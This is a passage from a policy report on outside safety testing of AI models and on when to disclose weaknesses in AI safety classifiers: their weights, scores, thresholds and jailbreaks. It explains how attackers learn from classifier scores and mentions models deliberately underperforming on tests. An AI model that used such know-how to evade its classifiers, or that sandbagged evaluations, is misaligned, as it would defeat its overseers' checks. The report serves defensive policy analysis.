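By default, OpenAI gives these testers models and information that it intends for public use. It gives deeper access, such as to models that will answer any request, only when the test requires it. Some organisations have also read models' written reasoning, which can show whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

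A review of methods is a weaker check than an independent test. To find out how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to assess its methods and results. It argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such large experiments. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. But the reviewers still had to rely on experiments run by the company whose claims they were checking.

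OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. The contract excerpts it released require written approval before publication and treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. Under those terms, a tester who found that a safeguard failed on an unreleased model would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public.

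OpenAI names reports that the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after its review. The process therefore allows independent publication, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it has ever refused approval, so readers can't tell whether the published reports are typical.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a tester may still want to be invited back, and the company decides whom to invite. In American financial auditing, the law sets rules on auditors' independence and government agencies enforce them. Casper and colleagues present this as a model for AI, and argue that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

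### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

A government tester can also lose its access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are one model with different safeguards, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and only vetted users can access the less restricted Mythos 5.1 directly.

About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had access. According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models.

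The public statements support the main point, though not every detail. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use Mythos 5.1 and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK's Cabinet Office said the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. None of these statements explains why Anthropic left the institute out.

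A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and was meant to make sure American systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days earlier.

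This doesn't fully explain what happened. Ticong points out that UK AISI had been allowed to test the earlier Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

The restriction didn't last long. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had reversed its request, so American companies could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI kept working together, and on October 23 they published separate reports on the Mythos 5 incident.

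Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself but still used external evaluators. One of them, METR, agreed with Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research. METR's tests were in a different field, however, so they can't replace UK AISI's unusual experience of attacking Anthropic's classifiers.

Late access is also less useful than early access. Ticong notes that a later review can still find problems, but the company can no longer fix them before launch. Anyone with an account could test Fable 5.1's classifiers from the day it came out, but a tester without Mythos 5.1 would lack a less restricted version of the model to compare it with when judging what those classifiers were holding back.

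Even when a company lets testers in, it may not let others see everything they find. In October 2026 METR completed a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic refused to give a committee of the UK Parliament the unredacted version, arguing that public disclosure of commercially sensitive details could help other AI developers move faster. On December 4, Byrne (2026) replied for the committee in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this was a reason to withhold the details from the public but not from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. The report isn't about classifiers, but a company can likewise show a classifier's scores to a regulator or a vetted tester without showing them to everyone.

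## When secrecy helps and when publication does

Computer security experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy adviser, proposed a way to tell when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki summarises the article in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Swire starts by asking how much publishing a piece of information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

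| | Publication helps defenders little | Publication helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other |
| **Publication helps attackers little** | Public domain: it hardly matters | Open source: publish it |

In Swire's model, the value of a secret depends on how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell one another. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the model, compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first burglar who comes up the path, but it won't catch the second if the first got away and described it.

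Software makes this worse for the defender. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. A hacker with one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of choosing the right way. A hacker who can keep buying copies needs 6.5 attempts on average and at most twelve. That hacker can then tell others the right way in, so they need only one attempt.

Two kinds of secret last longer. The first is a secret that attackers learn nothing about by trying, like a hidden camera that an intruder walks past. Anthropic's self-assessments are of this kind, because users never see them. The second is a secret that the defender keeps changing, for example by digging new pits and filling in old ones, so that what attackers learned last week no longer helps them. Retraining a classifier does this to some extent, if the new version doesn't share the old one's weaknesses.

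Publication helps most when many people have to install a fix and the defender can't reach them without also reaching attackers. Secrecy works better when the defender knows who its allies are and can order them to act. A classifier on a company's own servers has features of both cases. Its attackers resemble hackers, because each attempt takes little effort and they can share results online. Its defenders are more like an army, because the company can choose its testers and install a fix for every user at once. Secrecy therefore protects the classifier less than it would protect a military base, but the company also has less need to publicize a flaw to get it fixed.

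Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's example of the freezing program on a mailing list, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary (Aitel, 2004). Swire replied that this may be impossible when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel's objection holds for a classifier that anyone can download, while Swire's reply holds for one that requires an account the company can close.

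A more serious difficulty is estimating how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the model but thought this was harder than Swire allowed, and warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. Before UK AISI's attack, for example, a company could reasonably have concluded that attackers could learn little from verdicts alone.

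### Whether AI faults are harder to fix

Swire's case for openness depends on defenders being able to use what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that AI researchers could assume this. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and computers install the fix automatically. But criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which a software update can't change.

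Shevlane and Dafoe also considered who would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication matters most to attackers who could use a technique but couldn't discover it themselves. It makes little difference to those who could discover it, or to those who couldn't use it even after reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

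Shevlane and Dafoe's main examples were uses of AI against society, such as faked voices and text, whereas a jailbreak is a fault in a company's own product. Fixing such faults has gone better since 2020 than their argument might suggest. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of learning about the Amazon researchers' method, and customers didn't have to install anything. Shevlane and Dafoe had noted that a fix is easier when someone can impose it centrally.

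But the fix caused more false alarms, because requests to find flaws for defence can look much like requests to find them for attack. Shevlane and Dafoe described a similar problem, in which the "weakness" is partly a legitimate activity that people want to continue. UK AISI also describes its technique as a general method, not a one-off fault that a company can patch. AI companies can distribute a fix faster than most software makers, but they can be less sure that it is complete.

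### Weights and live scores

The best argument for releasing a classifier's weights is that other people can use it. A small company that can't afford to train its own gets a working safeguard, and any researcher can look for faults without asking permission. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard offers both benefits.

Releasing a classifier that guards a dangerous ability, though, gives attackers every advantage identified in Swire's model. Shevlane and Dafoe gave a related reason not to make detectors freely available, which is that people can often train an offensive system to evade a detector they have. Keeping the classifier's weights private is easier to defend because vetted testers can find many of the faults that a public release would expose.

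Whether to show live scores is a harder decision. A developer who can see that a harmless request barely crossed the threshold knows that a small change of wording may be enough to get it through, but an attacker can use the score in the same way. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it could carry almost ten bits of information, compared with at most one for a verdict. In practice it would carry less, because most scores cluster near 0 or 1, but an attacker would still learn much more from each attempt.

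Whether to reveal a classifier's scores depends partly on its purpose. OpenAI's Moderation tool shows its scores to developers who screen their own content and need to choose their own cutoffs. Someone asking a guarded model about pathogens has no such need, so the company can give that model's classifier scores to vetted testers and withhold them from everyone else.

### Threshold, design and policy

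An attacker gains little from knowing only the threshold. Knowing that a company flags everything above 0.7 doesn't help an attacker who can't see any scores, and one who can see them can narrow the threshold down by comparing flagged and unflagged examples. The threshold becomes useful to someone who has stolen or copied the classifier and wants to know which scores count as flags, though they could soon work that out from the company's verdicts too.

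Publishing the threshold a company uses wouldn't help honest outsiders much either, for the same reason. They would learn more from the classifier's error rates at that threshold. The company can publish those rates and still change the threshold whenever it likes.

The general design is the easiest part to release. Other companies can copy a good idea, such as judging a reply together with the question, and outsiders can point out what the design is likely to miss. Shevlane and Dafoe argue, however, that knowing how a detector works can sometimes help people avoid it. That risk is real, but there is evidence that it's modest. Anthropic told the participants in its first reward programme how the system was built, and thousands of hours of work still produced no universal jailbreak.

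Ordinary users have the most to gain from publication of the policy text. A biologist who can read what a classifier is supposed to block can tell a mistake from a deliberate rule, and experts can object if the rule blocks too much or too little. But a policy precise enough to train a weapons classifier may have to name the steps and materials that matter most, which would help someone trying to build a weapon. Publishing the categories with ordinary examples, and showing the most detailed passages only to vetted experts, would keep most of the benefit. Anthropic's public list of permitted and blocked cybersecurity tasks shows that a company can be fairly specific in at least some fields.

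### Known weaknesses

Timing matters more for known weaknesses than for any other item. Publishing a fault before there is a fix can reveal it to thousands of people when only a few had found it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report.

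Software users may accept that risk because they need to know what to install. Users of a hosted classifier don't have to install anything, so the usual reason for an immediate public warning doesn't apply. The best remaining argument for a public warning is that a company may ignore a private report. Swire counts accountability among the benefits of openness, and a company that expects publication has a reason to act quickly.

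The case for publishing is stronger once a company has fixed the flaw, because the details no longer work against that classifier and other companies can check theirs for the same fault. It is harder to decide whether to publish a weakness that nobody can fully repair. Swire's draft allows for secrecy when defenders have patched everything they can and one flaw remains, since publication would then help attackers without improving the defence. The company can still disclose that the flaw exists and how serious it is without explaining how to exploit it. Customers and governments need this information to decide how far to rely on the classifier.

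### How testers and companies disclose jailbreaks

UK AISI did roughly this in 2026. It told Anthropic and OpenAI about its results, then published a general account. It withheld all the code, the text of the attacks and some details of the algorithm to reduce the risk of others using them.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps explain the choice to publish without working tools. Less skilled attackers find such a publication harder to use, while companies that weren't warned privately still learn that they should watch for patterns across many requests. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication often prompts further work that makes a technique easier to apply. Withholding the code also makes it harder for independent researchers to check the result, although in this case both companies confirmed parts of it.

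Coordinated disclosure works only if the finder is willing to report the flaw. Swire's draft briefly mentions that a defender might bribe a talented hacker not to tell anyone how she got in, so that every other attacker would still have to start from nothing. Reward programmes are a legitimate version of this, paying for the report and giving the company time to act before the technique spreads.

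When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks. The announcement didn't mention payment. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.

A company that receives many reports has to decide which are urgent. Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

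| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives the user much more than existing tools, including weaker models, can |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little skill and few attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to obtain or already widely known |

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic proposed to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

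Under the last criterion, publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity because it becomes easier to obtain. That is a good reason for finders to report privately first. The first criterion will probably cause more argument, since Anthropic and at least one US official had already disagreed about whether to judge the Amazon researchers' method against weaker models. A shared scale can help the two sides see exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't determine which tools count as the baseline.

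### What the law lets companies withhold

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (reproduced in AGORA, 2025, an archive of AI laws and policies). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The "thresholds" that the framework must cover are levels of dangerous capability in the model, not the scores at which a classifier flags a request.

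A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Those grounds easily cover a classifier's weights, scores and unfixed weaknesses. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article by Swire that separates secrecy meant to stop attackers from secrecy meant to beat rivals. SB 53 allows both, but the duty to justify redactions should at least help readers tell which motive lies behind each one. The redaction clause doesn't give outside testers a right to see the redacted material.

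Under the European Union's approach, the regulator gets more information than the public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also send the office a report on each model, including the topics the model should refuse, all its safety measures and the limitations of those measures. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards.

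The code is also much more specific than SB 53 about outside testers. Signatories must generally have qualified independent evaluators assess a model before release, unless the model is comparably safe to an existing one or the signatories can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access may include the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.

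After release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. Comparably safe models are again exempt. Signatories publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the test data without permission. They also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering public safety. This should protect honest testers from losing their accounts for testing.

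A signatory also can't delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The contracts OpenAI has released protect publication less firmly, because they require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing.

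However, the examples of access mostly concern the model rather than the classifier in front of it, so an evaluator would still have to persuade the company that "adequate" access includes the classifier's scores.
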